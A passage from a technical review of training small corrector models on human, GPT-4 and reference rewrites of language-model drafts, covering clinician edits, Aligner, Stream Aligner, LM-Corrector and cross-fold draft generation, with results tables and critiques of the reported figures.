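| Qwen, half the ungrounded edits undone | 34% | 0.37 | 81% | 2.4 |
| Qwen, all ungrounded edits undone | 33% | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |
| Gemma, no training | 17% | 0.23 | 86% | 2.3 |
| Gemma, raw edits | 33% | 0.36 | 80% | 2.1 |
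| Gemma, all ungrounded edits undone | 30% | 0.36 | 88% | 3.2 |

Training on the raw edits made the summaries agree better with clinicians but less faithful to the notes. Llama's term match rose from 0.29 to 0.36, for example, while its accuracy fell from 2.9 to 1.95. Undoing the ungrounded edits kept nearly all the gain in agreement and restored most or all of the faithfulness. Qwen's intermediate result suggests that even an imperfect filter helps. Training on the clinicians' own summaries also reduced faithfulness in all three models, so GPT-5.5's editing is not the only cause.

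The percentages don't account for the length of the summaries. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on raw edits and 220 after training on grounded edits. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the model makes about six times as many unsupported claims per summary after training on raw edits as it did before training, and more than twice as many after training on grounded edits.

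Also undoing personal edits made Qwen and Llama more faithful but reduced their agreement with clinicians. Some of those edits were probably useful but mislabeled as personal. GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on whether an edit was general or personal in only 13 of 25 cases, about what guessing would achieve, and the experts were unanimous in only 16. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians 75% to 80% of the time on whether an edit was grounded.

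GPT-5.5 may also classify its own edits more easily. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering, Qwen's support score recovered only to 84%, compared with 88%.

Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and judged the model trained on raw edits less faithful than the untrained model in eight. When ungrounded edits were undone, the trained model was better in three, equal in six and worse in one. When personal edits were undone too, it was better in five, equal in one and worse in four.

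### Three ways to use an edit

Jeong and colleagues use each edited text as a target to imitate. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare this with two alternatives. In their setting, a model answers a request x with a draft y, and the user edits it to y′ with probability q(y′ | x, y). The cost c of the edit is the amount of text the user had to change, and the aim is a model whose drafts need little editing. A developer can use the logged edits in three ways:

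- As a target, by training the model to write y′ when given x.
- As a preference, by training it to favour y′ over y. The method they use, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of y′ relative to y, compared with the original model.
- As a cost, by training a second model to predict c from x and y, then using reinforcement learning to find drafts with a low predicted cost.

The theory assumes that users tend to edit toward better answers, in proportion to how much better those answers are. It also assumes that a user has a probability of at least γ of producing the best answer in a single edit, whatever the draft. Let D be the distance between the original model's distribution of answers and the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing reduces this distance to at most (1 − γ)D.

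A model that imitates the edits learns to produce a draft as it looks after one edit, so more training data won't remove the distance that the edit leaves. If D is 0.5, at most 0.1 remains when γ is 0.8, but as much as 0.45 may remain when users make only small repairs and γ is 0.1. Imitation therefore works best when users fix nearly everything in one edit.

Learning from preferences does not have this limit, because even a partial repair shows which direction is better. But it requires logged pairs that cover the kinds of answers the new model might give. Learning from cost works best when the cost is easy to predict and the original model already gives good answers fairly often.

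Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods with a user simulated by a language model and given hidden preferences, such as a question-and-answer style. The simulated user edited summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B. A "strong" user applied every preference, while a "weak" one applied a random subset. The table gives the average edit cost for the trained models when tested with a strong user, as a fraction of the draft's length (lower is better).

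| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation helped much more with data from strong users, as the theory predicts. Preference training did better with weak users, but on summaries with strong users it was worse than no training. Training on the sum of the two losses gave by far the best summaries, though it barely helped on emails with weak users. The last method trains several models and gradually shifts toward whichever one users edit least. It was never the best method, but it trailed the best by at most about 0.16, essentially the same as the largest gap for the summed losses. The researchers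 did not test learning from cost, which they found hard to implement.

None of these methods separates edits that the model's input supports from edits that add outside information. A preference for the edited text y′ over the draft y still rewards adding a laboratory result that was not in that input.

### From drafters to correctors

Both papers train the drafter, which does not take a draft as input, so applying their results to a separate corrector is an inference. The theory carries over quite directly. A corrector trained on the same pairs learns q, the user's way of editing. If it learned q perfectly, one pass over the original drafts would give the same distribution of answers as the drafter trained by imitation, with the same remaining distance.

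A corrector can also run again on its own output. Under the theory's assumptions, each pass multiplies the distance by at most 1 − γ. If γ is 0.1, five passes would reduce a distance of 0.5 to 0.3 or less. Real correctors may do worse, because later passes start from drafts unlike those in training. If the training edits were ungrounded, each pass may also add an invented detail.

Whether an edit is grounded depends on the trained model's input, and a corrector may be given more than the drafter was. If the corrector's input includes the laboratory results, an edit that adds one of them is grounded, and the corrector can learn to look the value up. A developer should therefore filter edits against the corrector's input, which may keep many that would be useless for training the drafter.

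## Rewrites by a stronger model in Aligner

Human edits require paid annotators or a product in daily use, but a stronger language model can rewrite drafts whenever a developer needs corrections, following the same instructions for each one. Ji and colleagues relied heavily on such rewrites, mixed with human ones, to train Aligner, a corrector meant to make chatbot answers more helpful and less harmful.

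### Where the corrections came from

The data began with 27,000 questions from public collections, including Stanford's Alpaca instructions, conversations that ChatGPT users shared, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains many attempts to provoke harmful answers. Eight open models then wrote 57,000 drafts. The models were Alpaca-7B, three sizes of Vicuna, two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and two Llama 2 models that the researchers trained on Alpaca's instructions. After correction and filtering, 50,000 triples of question, draft and correction remained.

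GPT-4 wrote about 43.1% of the corrections, human annotators 27.1%, and Llama 2 70B Chat 6.7%. The paper does not explain the other 23.1%, or about 11,500 triples. They may be drafts that needed no correction, because Ji and colleagues kept the content of answers that already met their principles. If so, nearly a quarter of the data consists of identity pairs or something close to them, whereas HelpSteer3 had none.

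The corrector is trained on a mixture of rewrites from GPT-4, Llama 2 and human annotators, so we can't tell from its results which source contributed most. To compare the sources more cleanly, researchers could have each one rewrite the same drafts and then train a separate corrector on each set of rewrites. Ji and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### What the rewriting prompt leaves out

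GPT-4 received the question, the draft, a list of rules, and a critique listing the rules the draft broke. Its instructions were to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, not to write a new answer or use outside information, and to return a harmless draft unchanged.

GPT-4 has far more knowledge than the models that wrote the drafts, but these instructions prevent it from using most of that knowledge. If a harmless draft gives the wrong date for a battle, GPT-4 should leave the date unchanged. Pairs made this way should therefore contain few factual repairs or better explanations. Their quality is limited by GPT-4's skill at removing harmful content, which is much narrower than its skill at answering questions. The restriction does help by keeping out the ungrounded additions that caused trouble with clinicians' edits.

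It is unclear how closely GPT-4 followed the instructions, because the only example in the prompt contradicts them. In the example, someone asks how to embarrass a person who insulted them. The draft starts by advising against revenge and then lists some petty ways to get it. The smallest edit would delete the list, but the example replaces the whole draft with three sentences that share little of its wording.

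The human annotators had a broader task. They first wrote a harmless answer and then, with both it and the draft available, wrote a final correction that also had to be helpful. The paper gives no rewriting prompt aimed at helpfulness, so the human corrections are the only documented source of added information.

### Warming up on copies

Before training the corrector on the full data, Aligner has an optional warm-up on identity pairs, where the correction is the same as the draft. The idea comes from residual networks, in which each layer learns a change to its input instead of a new output. After the warm-up, the corrector can already copy the draft, so it only has to learn where to change it.

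The warm-up can help only by giving a short training run a better starting point, because the second stage uses the same loss with or without it and so has the same ideal corrector.

An early version of the paper compares correctors that had no warm-up with others first trained on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 identity pairs, and reports that 10,000 works best. The numbers behind this are hard to believe. One comparison measures the harmlessness of corrected Alpaca-7B answers on BeaverTails, a set of 700 test questions covering 14 kinds of harm, as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The corrector without a warm-up loses by 47 points to the 1,000-pair version, which loses by 47 to the 5,000-pair version, which loses by 44 to the 10,000-pair version. Yet the corrector without a warm-up also loses to the 10,000-pair version by only 44.

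The ordinary Aligner beat Alpaca's uncorrected drafts by 47 points on the same test, which should leave little room for such large gains at every step. Most of the other entries also closely match the gap between corrected and uncorrected answers, so perhaps the comparisons used uncorrected drafts by mistake. Either way, the table is not good evidence for any particular amount of warm-up. Ji and colleagues write that they usually skip the warm-up because the right amount is hard to determine.

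### The loss as an upper bound

Users see only the combined output of drafter and corrector, and the paper derives the corrector's loss from that combined system. Let π(d | x) be the probability that the drafter answers question x with draft d. The system can reach the correction y′ through any draft, so its total probability of writing y′ is

P(y′ | x) = Σ π(d | x) · p(y′ | x, d)

with the sum running over all possible drafts d. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as its term for y, the draft in the training data. Taking negative logarithms gives

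−log P(y′ | x) ≤ −log p(y′ | x, y) − log π(y | x)

The last term does not depend on the corrector, so minimising the ordinary corrector loss, −log p(y′ | x, y), lowers an upper bound on the loss of the whole system. This holds even when the drafter is available only as an online service.

The bound is very loose, however. Suppose the drafter gave each token of a 100-token draft a probability of 50%. The whole draft then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so even if the corrector always turns it into y′, the bound shows only that the system writes y′ with a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The true probability could be far higher if the corrector also turns other drafts into y′, since the bound doesn't include them.

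The inequality is also of little use when the drafter changes. GPT-4 and Claude 2 wrote none of the training drafts. If GPT-4 would almost never write what Alpaca wrote, −log π(y | x) is too large for the inequality to be useful. How Aligner handles GPT-4's own drafts then depends on how well it generalises, which only an experiment can show.

### How to read the scores

Ji and colleagues compare each corrected answer with its draft. Their score is the share of comparisons the corrected answer wins minus the share it loses, with ties counted in the total. A score of +18.6% means that wins exceeded losses by 18.6% of all comparisons, not that answers became 18.6% more helpful. The table gives the counts behind four sets of scores for the 7-billion-parameter Aligner on BeaverTails.

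| Drafter | More helpful / tie / less | Score | Less harmful / tie / more | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 290 / 336 / 53 | +34.9 | 329 / 371 / 0 | +47.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 304 / 127 / 268 | +5.2 | 38 / 639 / 21 | +2.4 |
| Claude 2 | 529 / 46 / 122 | +58.4 | 213 / 486 / 1 | +30.3 |
| GPT-4 | 284 / 259 / 154 | +18.6 | 186 / 507 / 6 | +25.8 |

Aligner rarely made an answer more harmful, but it made 22% of GPT-4's answers less helpful. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the gain in helpfulness was small because Aligner made 43% of answers more helpful and 38% less helpful.

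The headline figure in the paper's latest version is a 68.9% average gain in helpfulness for the 7B Aligner, measured on empathetic conversation and dialogue summaries. The average gain over the same 11 drafters is 21.9% on two sets of safety questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, which mostly invite harmful answers. Neither figure is good evidence of how much Aligner helps with ordinary requests.

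GPT-4 made the first judgment in each comparison and was told to call as few ties as possible. It had also written many of the corrections that Aligner was trained to imitate. According to AlpacaEval's public leaderboard, GPT-4 may favour longer answers and models trained on its own outputs when it acts as a judge. Both concerns apply here. Correction lengthened GPT-4's answers from an average of 80 to 128 and Claude 2's from 26 to 90 (the paper doesn't give the unit), and Claude 2 had the largest gain in helpfulness. But length can't explain all of the improvement, because Alpaca-7B's answers stayed the same length and still improved by an average of 36.5 points over the two safety sets, while Llama 2 13B Chat's became a quarter shorter and gained 17.8.

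Human judgments agree closely with GPT-4's. For example, when a 2-billion-parameter Aligner corrected GPT-4, the gain in helpfulness was 14.0 points by human judgment and 12.5 by GPT-4's. However, the paper describes annotators checking GPT-4's verdicts and reasoning. If the human scores came from that procedure, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if people had judged independently.

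The safety results give a rough test of whether Aligner works on drafts from models that weren't in its training data. Six of the 11 drafters had also written training drafts, and their average gains were 22.6 points in helpfulness and 29.7 in harmlessness. The other five gained an average of 21.0 and 16.7 points, or 10.3 and 11.8 without Claude 2. Aligner can therefore improve drafts from models it wasn't trained on. The gains may be smaller because the training data covered these models' errors less well, or because most of them were stronger or safer to begin with and their drafts needed less correction.

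### What a small corrector can add to a strong drafter

Even if a corrector can do no better than its source of corrections, Aligner can improve GPT-4's answers in some respects. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it added several percentage points for most of the weak drafters but only about 0.1 for GPT-4. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell slightly. To raise GPT-4's scores on these tests, Aligner would have needed knowledge that GPT-4 lacked, and its training data offered little of that knowledge.

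Yet the 2B Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval from 55.0 to 58.3, a gain equivalent to about 27 questions. A corrector can raise this score by changing the tone, adding a useful suggestion or softening a refusal, without knowing more about the subject than the model that wrote the draft.

The 70B Aligner improved helpfulness more than the smaller versions did, but improved harmlessness by about the same amount. Averaged over the 11 drafters, helpfulness rose by 21.9 points with the 7B version, 20.2 with the 13B and 30.8 with the 70B, while harmlessness rose by 23.8, 26.0 and 24.4. Removing harmful content seems to be a simple pattern that a small model can learn completely, while making an answer more useful benefits from a more capable model. Training the 7B Aligner on more data did not steadily increase helpfulness. The average gains were 20.7, 14.5, 19.8 and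 21.9 points with 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 triples, so differences of a few points between versions are probably noise.

A strong drafter may already have the skill that the corrector supplies. GPT-4 received rules and a critique when it rewrote answers, but not when it answered the test questions. When Ji and colleagues asked it to critique and revise its own answers on BeaverTails, it achieved most of the improvement that the 13B Aligner did. Helpfulness rose by 31.7 points, compared with 33.9 with Aligner, and harmlessness rose by 19.9, compared with 25.1.

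A simpler prompt only asks the drafter to revise its answer according to a set of principles. Its effects varied widely between drafters. The table compares this prompt with the 7B Aligner, using scores averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Drafter | Own revision, helpfulness | Own revision, harmlessness | Aligner, helpfulness | Aligner, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | −20.5 | +10.5 | +19.2 | +22.6 |
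| Llama 2 7B Chat | +1.9 | +30.1 | +7.1 | +14.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +48.5 | +9.0 | −0.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-4 | +20.2 | +9.7 | +17.5 | +26.9 |

Vicuna 7B's answers became less helpful when it revised them, so a trained corrector could help a lot. Llama 2 70B Chat's answers improved far more when it revised them itself than when Aligner did. If a developer can call a strong drafter a second time, self-revision is worth trying before training a corrector.

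A separate corrector is more useful when the developer wants a specific behaviour that the drafter doesn't show by default. The original 7B Aligner made GPT-4's replies to emotional messages less empathetic, with a score of −10.1, because its general training pairs contained too few examples of added empathy. Ji and colleagues then trained it further on corrections that GPT-4 and a 70B Llama model wrote for about 4,300 such messages. The score rose to +51.3, and the extra training took under half an hour on eight GPUs.

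Such changes can also remove something valuable. In one of the paper's examples, a user is proud of a shelf built from odd parts. Llama 2 70B Chat's response congratulates the user and offers help with any concerns about stability. The 13B Aligner's correction copies the first three sentences exactly, but replaces the mention of stability with an unfounded assurance that the shelf will be sturdy. It then ends with a long, rambling offer of support.

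### Preference pairs as drafts and corrections

Developers can avoid rewriting altogether by reusing an existing collection of preference pairs, each of which records two answers to the same question and which one people preferred. The rejected answer becomes the draft and the preferred answer becomes the correction. Ji and colleagues trained a corrector this way on HH-RLHF, then compared its corrections of Alpaca-7B's answers with the answers of Alpaca-7B retrained on the same pairs by direct preference optimisation. The corrected answers were more helpful in 1,609 cases and less helpful in 761, with 378 ties, a net win rate of +30.9%. The net win rate for harmlessness was +5.6%.

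So preference pairs can train a working corrector. But nobody wrote the preferred answer as a repair of the rejected one, so the pair, like a reference answer, may teach the corrector to write a new answer instead of revising the draft. Ji and colleagues consider purpose-made corrections better for this reason and use them for the main Aligner, though they do not compare the two kinds of data directly.

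Another experiment bears on whether seeing the draft helps. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B to give the same corrections as direct answers, without showing it the drafts. The original Alpaca-7B's answers, once corrected by Aligner, were only slightly better than this model's on BeaverTails, by 2.4 points in helpfulness and 0.3 in harmlessness. On HarmfulQA they were 23.1 points more helpful and 0.4 points less harmful. Reading the draft apparently did not improve safety, perhaps because a polite refusal is much the same whatever the draft contained. The gain in helpfulness on HarmfulQA is harder to interpret, since Aligner is built on Llama 2 and Alpaca-7B on its predecessor.

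### Training the drafter on Aligner's corrections

Running a corrector on every answer takes extra compute and time. A developer can avoid this by using the corrector once on a large set of drafts and training the drafter on the results. When the corrector is the smaller model, this is a form of weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's output. The usual worry is that the stronger model will also learn the weaker one's mistakes. Ji and colleagues hope to reduce that risk by having the weaker model improve an existing answer instead of writing one from scratch.

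In the Aligner paper's largest test, a 13B Aligner supplied the training answers for a 70B model based on Llama 2. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers improved the 70B model by 8.2 points in helpfulness and 61.6 in harmlessness. The paper presents this as a success, which it was for harmlessness, but running Aligner on the original model's answers had improved helpfulness by 38.3 points and harmlessness by 58.6. In a direct comparison with the original model plus Aligner, the retrained model was 8.9 points more harmless but 53.1 points less helpful.

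Ji and colleagues attribute the lost helpfulness to overly cautious answers. This is plausible because caution is easy to imitate without a draft, while the useful details in a corrected answer vary from question to question. Running Aligner again on the retrained model's answers recovered only 8.9 points of helpfulness.

Aligner also treats each corrected answer as preferred over its draft and trains smaller models on these preferences. Direct preference optimisation made Alpaca-7B 51.3 points less helpful and 57.1 points less harmful, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data improved it on both measures. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the preferences had a similar effect on Alpaca-7B, but it improved a 13B model by 21.6 points in helpfulness and 43.9 in harmlessness.

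### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects only complete drafts, and by then an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step three, the corrector has to redo most of the problem. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects each sentence as soon as the drafter writes it, and the drafter then continues from the corrected text. The corrector needs to repair only step three, and the drafter completes the remaining steps.

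Each training example contains a question, the answer so far, the next sentence of the draft and a correction of that sentence. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 110B wrote the corrections, following the principle of rewriting bad sentences, improving neutral ones and keeping good ones. Separate datasets cover about 22,500 prompts from HH-RLHF and 3,504 problems from the three easiest levels of MATH.

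Unlike Aligner's prompt, this principle allows the rewriter to supply missing knowledge. In one example, the draft incorrectly converts the base-12 number 1531 to 2989 in base 10. The correction includes the working, 1728 + 720 + 36 + 1 = 2485, so a corrector trained on such pairs can learn the method as well as the answer.

On mathematics, an 8B corrector improved the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 11.3 points, and a 2B corrector improved it by 6.1 in nearly half the time. For the stronger Llama 3 70B, an 8B corrector added 3.5 points. A 70B corrector built from the drafter itself added 3.6 after 15 rounds and up to 4.1 after five more, so a corrector nearly nine times larger gained at most 0.6 points more. Lou and colleagues also trained ordinary Aligners for the same task and needed a 70B one to match their 2B sentence-level corrector. When the drafter does most of the reasoning, a much weaker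 corrector can still be useful.

The results for chatbot answers are less convincing. Lou and colleagues report that a 2B corrector improved Llama 2 70B Chat by 41.2 points in helpfulness and 36.0 in harmlessness, against 21.3 and 7.2 for Aligner. These figures depend on when correction stops:

| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2 | −29.2 |
| 3 | +76.1 | +9.7 |
| 5 | +62.7 | −13.0 |
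| 7 | +41.2 | +36.0 |
| 8 | +27.9 | +20.0 |
| 10 | +9.9 | +22.2 |

The headline result comes from round 7, which has the highest harmlessness score. In round 10, the answers improved helpfulness less than Aligner's did. The researchers attribute the decline in helpfulness to excessive length and the large swings to unstable evaluation. A developer would have to use separate questions to choose the stopping point before trusting a figure like 41.2.

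Sentence-level correction also needs a drafter that can continue from edited text, which some commercial services do not allow. Where a service does allow it, users wait much less for an answer to begin. Aligner took ten times as long to produce its first token because it had to wait for the whole draft.

Lou and colleagues also found a way to adjust how much a trained corrector edits. They recorded the model's internal activations while it processed copied answers and corrected ones, and extracted the main direction in which the two differed. Adding this direction to the activations made the corrector change more of the draft, and subtracting it made the corrector copy more, with a roughly linear effect on the amount of text changed. A developer could use this to make the corrector edit less when the drafter is strong, without collecting new identity pairs. The experiment measured only how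 much the text changed, not whether the edits that disappear first are harmful or useful.

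## Reference answers as corrections in LM-Corrector

For Aligner, GPT-4 or a human annotator had to write a new correction for each draft. Many datasets already pair every question with a human-written answer, called a reference, which a developer can use as the correction at no extra cost. A large model answers the dataset's questions to produce the drafts, and a small model learns to turn them into the references. The drafts contain the large model's real errors, but the quality of the corrections depends on the dataset, and no reference was written to fix the mistakes in a particular draft.

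In translation research, *eSCAPE* (2018) machine-translated the source side of existing translation collections and used the human translations as corrections. *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to large language models and called its corrector LM-Corrector.

### Five drafts and one reference

The drafter is usually PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters. The corrector is a version of T5 with 250 million, about 1/250 the size. PaLM receives an instruction and a few worked examples but no training on the dataset. It writes five drafts, four by sampling and one by choosing the most probable token at each step. The corrector reads the question x and all five drafts together, and its loss on the reference y* is

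−log p(y* | x, y₁, …, y₅)

Vernikos and colleagues tested four tasks: correcting learners' English (60,000 examples for training and validation), describing a restaurant from a list of facts (35,000 training examples), summarising a news article in one sentence (204,000) and translating English into German (200,000). The translation drafts came from XGLM, a model with 2.9 billion parameters. The table gives the standard score for each task, which measures agreement with human references. Higher scores are better.

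| System | Grammar (F0.5) | Restaurants (ROUGE-2) | Summaries (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 59.9 | 35.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 |
| Draft most similar to the other drafts | 58.9 | 35.7 | – | 18.0 |
| Draft closest to the reference | 63.9 | 37.1 | – | 21.2 |
| Small model trained without drafts | 59.4 | 45.3 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
| LM-Corrector, one draft | 62.5 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 24.5 |
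| LM-Corrector, five drafts | 62.5 | 45.6 | 16.5 | 25.2 |

LM-Corrector beat the large model on every task. On the restaurant and translation tasks, it also beat the draft closest to the reference, which nobody could pick without having the reference. A corrector can beat even that draft because it can write words that appear in none of the drafts.

The fourth row shows the same small model trained on the same references without drafts. It did nearly as well on restaurants as it did with drafts, and slightly better on summaries. The drafts added 3.1 points on grammar and 1.8 on translation. So most of the 10.5-point gain over PaLM on restaurants came from training on the references. PaLM was given five examples of how these descriptions are worded, while the small model was trained on 35,000. Since the score rewards matching that wording, the gain may overstate the difference in quality,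 and there was no human evaluation to check this. The translation result is more convincing, because drafts also improved COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, from 75.2 to 77.5.

Drafts help most when the small model has little training data. With only 1,000 grammar examples, the corrector scored about 15 points higher than the small model without drafts, though PaLM alone still beat both. With the full data and an 11-billion-parameter T5 in place of the small model, the advantage from drafts shrank to 0.5 points.

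### What several drafts add

Using five drafts instead of one improved results by 0.8 points on restaurants and 0.6 on translation, and made almost no difference on the other two tasks. Extra drafts can matter more in speech recognition, where the corrector usually has no access to the recording. In *N-best T5* (Ma, Gales and colleagues, 2023), a T5 corrector that read only the recogniser's top draft raised the word error rate on clean recordings from 2.88% to 3.02%, while one that read ten drafts lowered it to 2.67%. Differences between the drafts show where the recogniser was uncertain, and often supply the right word.

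Making the corrector choose one of the ten drafts, while also using the recogniser's scores, lowered the rate further, to 2.54%. In LM-Corrector's restaurant results, by contrast, free rewriting did much better than choosing a draft. A speech corrector that writes freely can substitute a word that fits the sentence but sounds nothing like the recording.

Imitating one reference is also a poor fit for mathematics, where a problem can have many correct solutions. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a model that reads several solutions and is rewarded when its own final answer is correct. The model could succeed by copying the majority answer if that answer were usually right, so the training data include every group of solutions in which the majority is wrong, plus some easier groups so that rewards are not too rare. *Reasoning over mathematical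 objects* (2026) trains a single model both to write the drafts and to combine them, and the drafts are on-policy throughout training.

### Does the corrector use the drafts?

A corrector trained on references may ignore its drafts. The most direct test is to remove the drafts, which barely changed the restaurant score, as the table of scores shows. When Vernikos and colleagues instead removed the list of facts and left only the drafts, the restaurant score fell from 45.6 to 44.5, still 9.4 points above PaLM. The model can therefore learn to use drafts when it has no other input, and on this task either input alone is nearly enough.

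Vernikos and colleagues also tested changing the drafter after training. They trained the grammar corrector on drafts from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, then gave it drafts from PaLM models of two other sizes.

| Drafter | Drafter alone | Corrected, one draft | Corrected, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 65.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

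The drafters' scores span 16.8 points, but the corrected scores with five drafts span only 3.3. The corrector uses the drafts, since even the weakest ones raised its score above the 59.4 that the small model got without drafts, but it also relies heavily on the learner's original sentence. Vernikos and colleagues describe the narrow range of corrected scores as robustness. That is fair for a weak drafter, but correcting the strongest drafter's output did not improve the score with five drafts and lowered it with one.

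The clearest sign that a corrector can depend on its drafts comes from summarisation. Vernikos and colleagues trained another corrector on drafts from Pegasus, a specialised summarisation model. The corrector scored 23.8, far above the 17.0 that the small model reached alone, so it must have kept much of what Pegasus wrote. However, it did not improve on the 23.9 that Pegasus scored without correction.

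The same doubt applies to personalised rewriting. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter corrector to adapt generic answers to a particular user. The training targets are the reference answers in LaMP, a benchmark of personal data, such as the tag a user gave a film. GPT-4.1 mini writes a generic draft without seeing the user's history. It then uses an example from that history to write reasoning that connects the draft to a personalised answer. The researchers filter the results for consistency and brevity.

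The reasoning shows the corrector how to get from the draft to the reference, but GPT-4.1 mini made it up afterwards. The user never revised a generic answer. When Hao and colleagues used drafts from three other models, accuracy on film tags was 46.5%, 46.9% and 46.7%. They conclude that the method works with any drafter. Another possible explanation for the similar results is that the corrector chooses tags mostly from the film's description and the user's history. Training a version without drafts would help to settle this.

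### References that are too far from the draft

A corrector may learn to change too much even if it reads its drafts. *An Empirical Study of Automatic Post-Editing* (2022) points out that a human editor normally makes the smallest change that fixes a translation, so different drafts lead to different edits. When the correction is a reference instead, the corrector learns to replace even a good translation if it is worded differently.

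Lee, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Semi-Supervised Learning of Automatic Post-Editing*, compared the size of the changes in eSCAPE's roughly 7 million pairs with that of real human edits. In about a fifth of the pairs, the distance between draft and reference was more than three standard deviations from the average for human edits. At most a ninth of any distribution can be that far from its own average, so references and human edits clearly differ.

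As a remedy, LM-Corrector kept a pair only if the distance between the draft and the reference was within two standard deviations of the human average, and 58.5% of pairs met this condition. For the rest, it kept the reference but replaced the draft with a copy of the reference containing planted errors. With this mix, 17.0 edits per 100 words were still needed, compared with about 17.3 when the drafts were all machine translations or all copies with planted errors.

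Another remedy leaves the training pairs unchanged. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, used a separate model to mark the words in a draft that were probably right, then forced the corrector to keep them. On English–German, the drafts needed 19.06 edits per 100 words. Ordinary correction lowered this only to 18.91, apparently because needless changes cancelled most of the improvements. Protecting the marked words lowered it to 18.26.

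### Drafts that are too clean

PaLM had no training on these datasets beyond the examples in its prompt. A drafter trained on the same examples that supply the references has already learned many of the answers, so it makes few errors on those questions and the corrector has little to learn from.

Ghosh, Rasooli and colleagues (2024), in *Failing Forward*, tested a speech recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Its word error rate was 2.2% on its training recordings and 4.6% on new ones. A corrector trained on the recogniser's drafts of the training recordings lowered the error rate on new recordings only from 4.6% to 4.4%.

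Ghosh and colleagues then had a recogniser trained on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, transcribe LibriSpeech's training recordings. With a corrector trained on those drafts, the recogniser reached 3.9% on the audiobook test, although it had never trained on audiobooks, compared with 7.4% when the corrector was trained on drafts of VoxPopuli instead. The 3.9% system had learned from two collections, so the extra data may explain part of its lead over the original system. The same comparison on two other test sets gave even larger gains.

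A developer with only one dataset can get realistic drafts by holding out part of it:

1. Split the dataset into, say, ten parts, or folds.
2. Train a drafter on nine folds and use it to write drafts for the tenth.
3. Repeat this with a new drafter for each fold, until every question has a draft from a model that never saw its answer.
4. Train the corrector on these drafts and the references, and train the drafter for actual use on all ten folds.

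Hrinchuk, Popova and Ginsburg (2019), in *Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformer Sequence-to-sequence Model*, did this with ten recognisers on LibriSpeech. The corrector lowered the word error rate on difficult recordings from 11.95% to 9.96%, but on clean ones only from 3.86% to 3.81%. Adding drafts made from distorted audio, or with parts of the recogniser randomly switched off, lowered the rates to 9.34% and 3.54%. These training drafts had an average error rate of about 14% or higher, much higher than that of the drafts from clean test recordings. The researchers suggest this is why clean recordings improved less.

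The way the data are split also matters. In *Text-to-SQL Error Correction with Language Models of Code*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) correct database queries that a model has written from English questions. Because the databases at test time are new, the researchers put all the questions about a given database in the same fold. With a random split, each drafter would have been trained on the same databases it then had to write queries for, and its drafts would probably have contained too few errors again.

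With five folds, the correctors raised the share of queries that matched the reference by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points for three drafters, which amounts to repairing 8% to 17% of the queries that had failed to match. The correctors were trained and tested only on wrong queries, so the experiment does not show how often they would break a correct one.

These drafts were also worse than those the corrector received at test time, needing an average of 2.3 to 3.1 edits compared with 1.5 to 1.8. The fold drafters may have been weaker because each trained on less data, or the training questions may have been harder. The training data also included the drafters' lower-ranked attempts, but these don't seem to explain the difference, since a development set made only of top-ranked attempts needed even more edits.

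Using fewer folds requires fewer training runs but makes each drafter weaker. Each drafter trains on 90% of the data with ten folds, but only half with two. *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2023) used two folds to get weak drafters that would produce plenty of errors for a model that detects wrong queries. The resulting mix of right and wrong queries was similar to that on new databases. *Speak to your Parser* (2020) trained on 80% of the data and drafted the other 20%, repeating this process for a total of three rounds. For a model as large as PaLM, even two extra training runs would take a great deal of compute. Prompting avoids these runs, provided the references were not in the model's original training data.

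### Planting the errors instead

*Generate Then Correct* also uses reference answers as corrections, but it does not use the drafter's own errors. The task is to extract structured opinions from restaurant reviews. For "The sushi was fresh but overpriced", one correct label has four elements: the category "food quality", a positive sentiment, the subject "sushi" and the opinion word "fresh". The drafter, a small T5 model, trains for 20 passes over only 834 sentences in one dataset and 1,264 in the other, so its drafts of those sentences would probably contain few errors.

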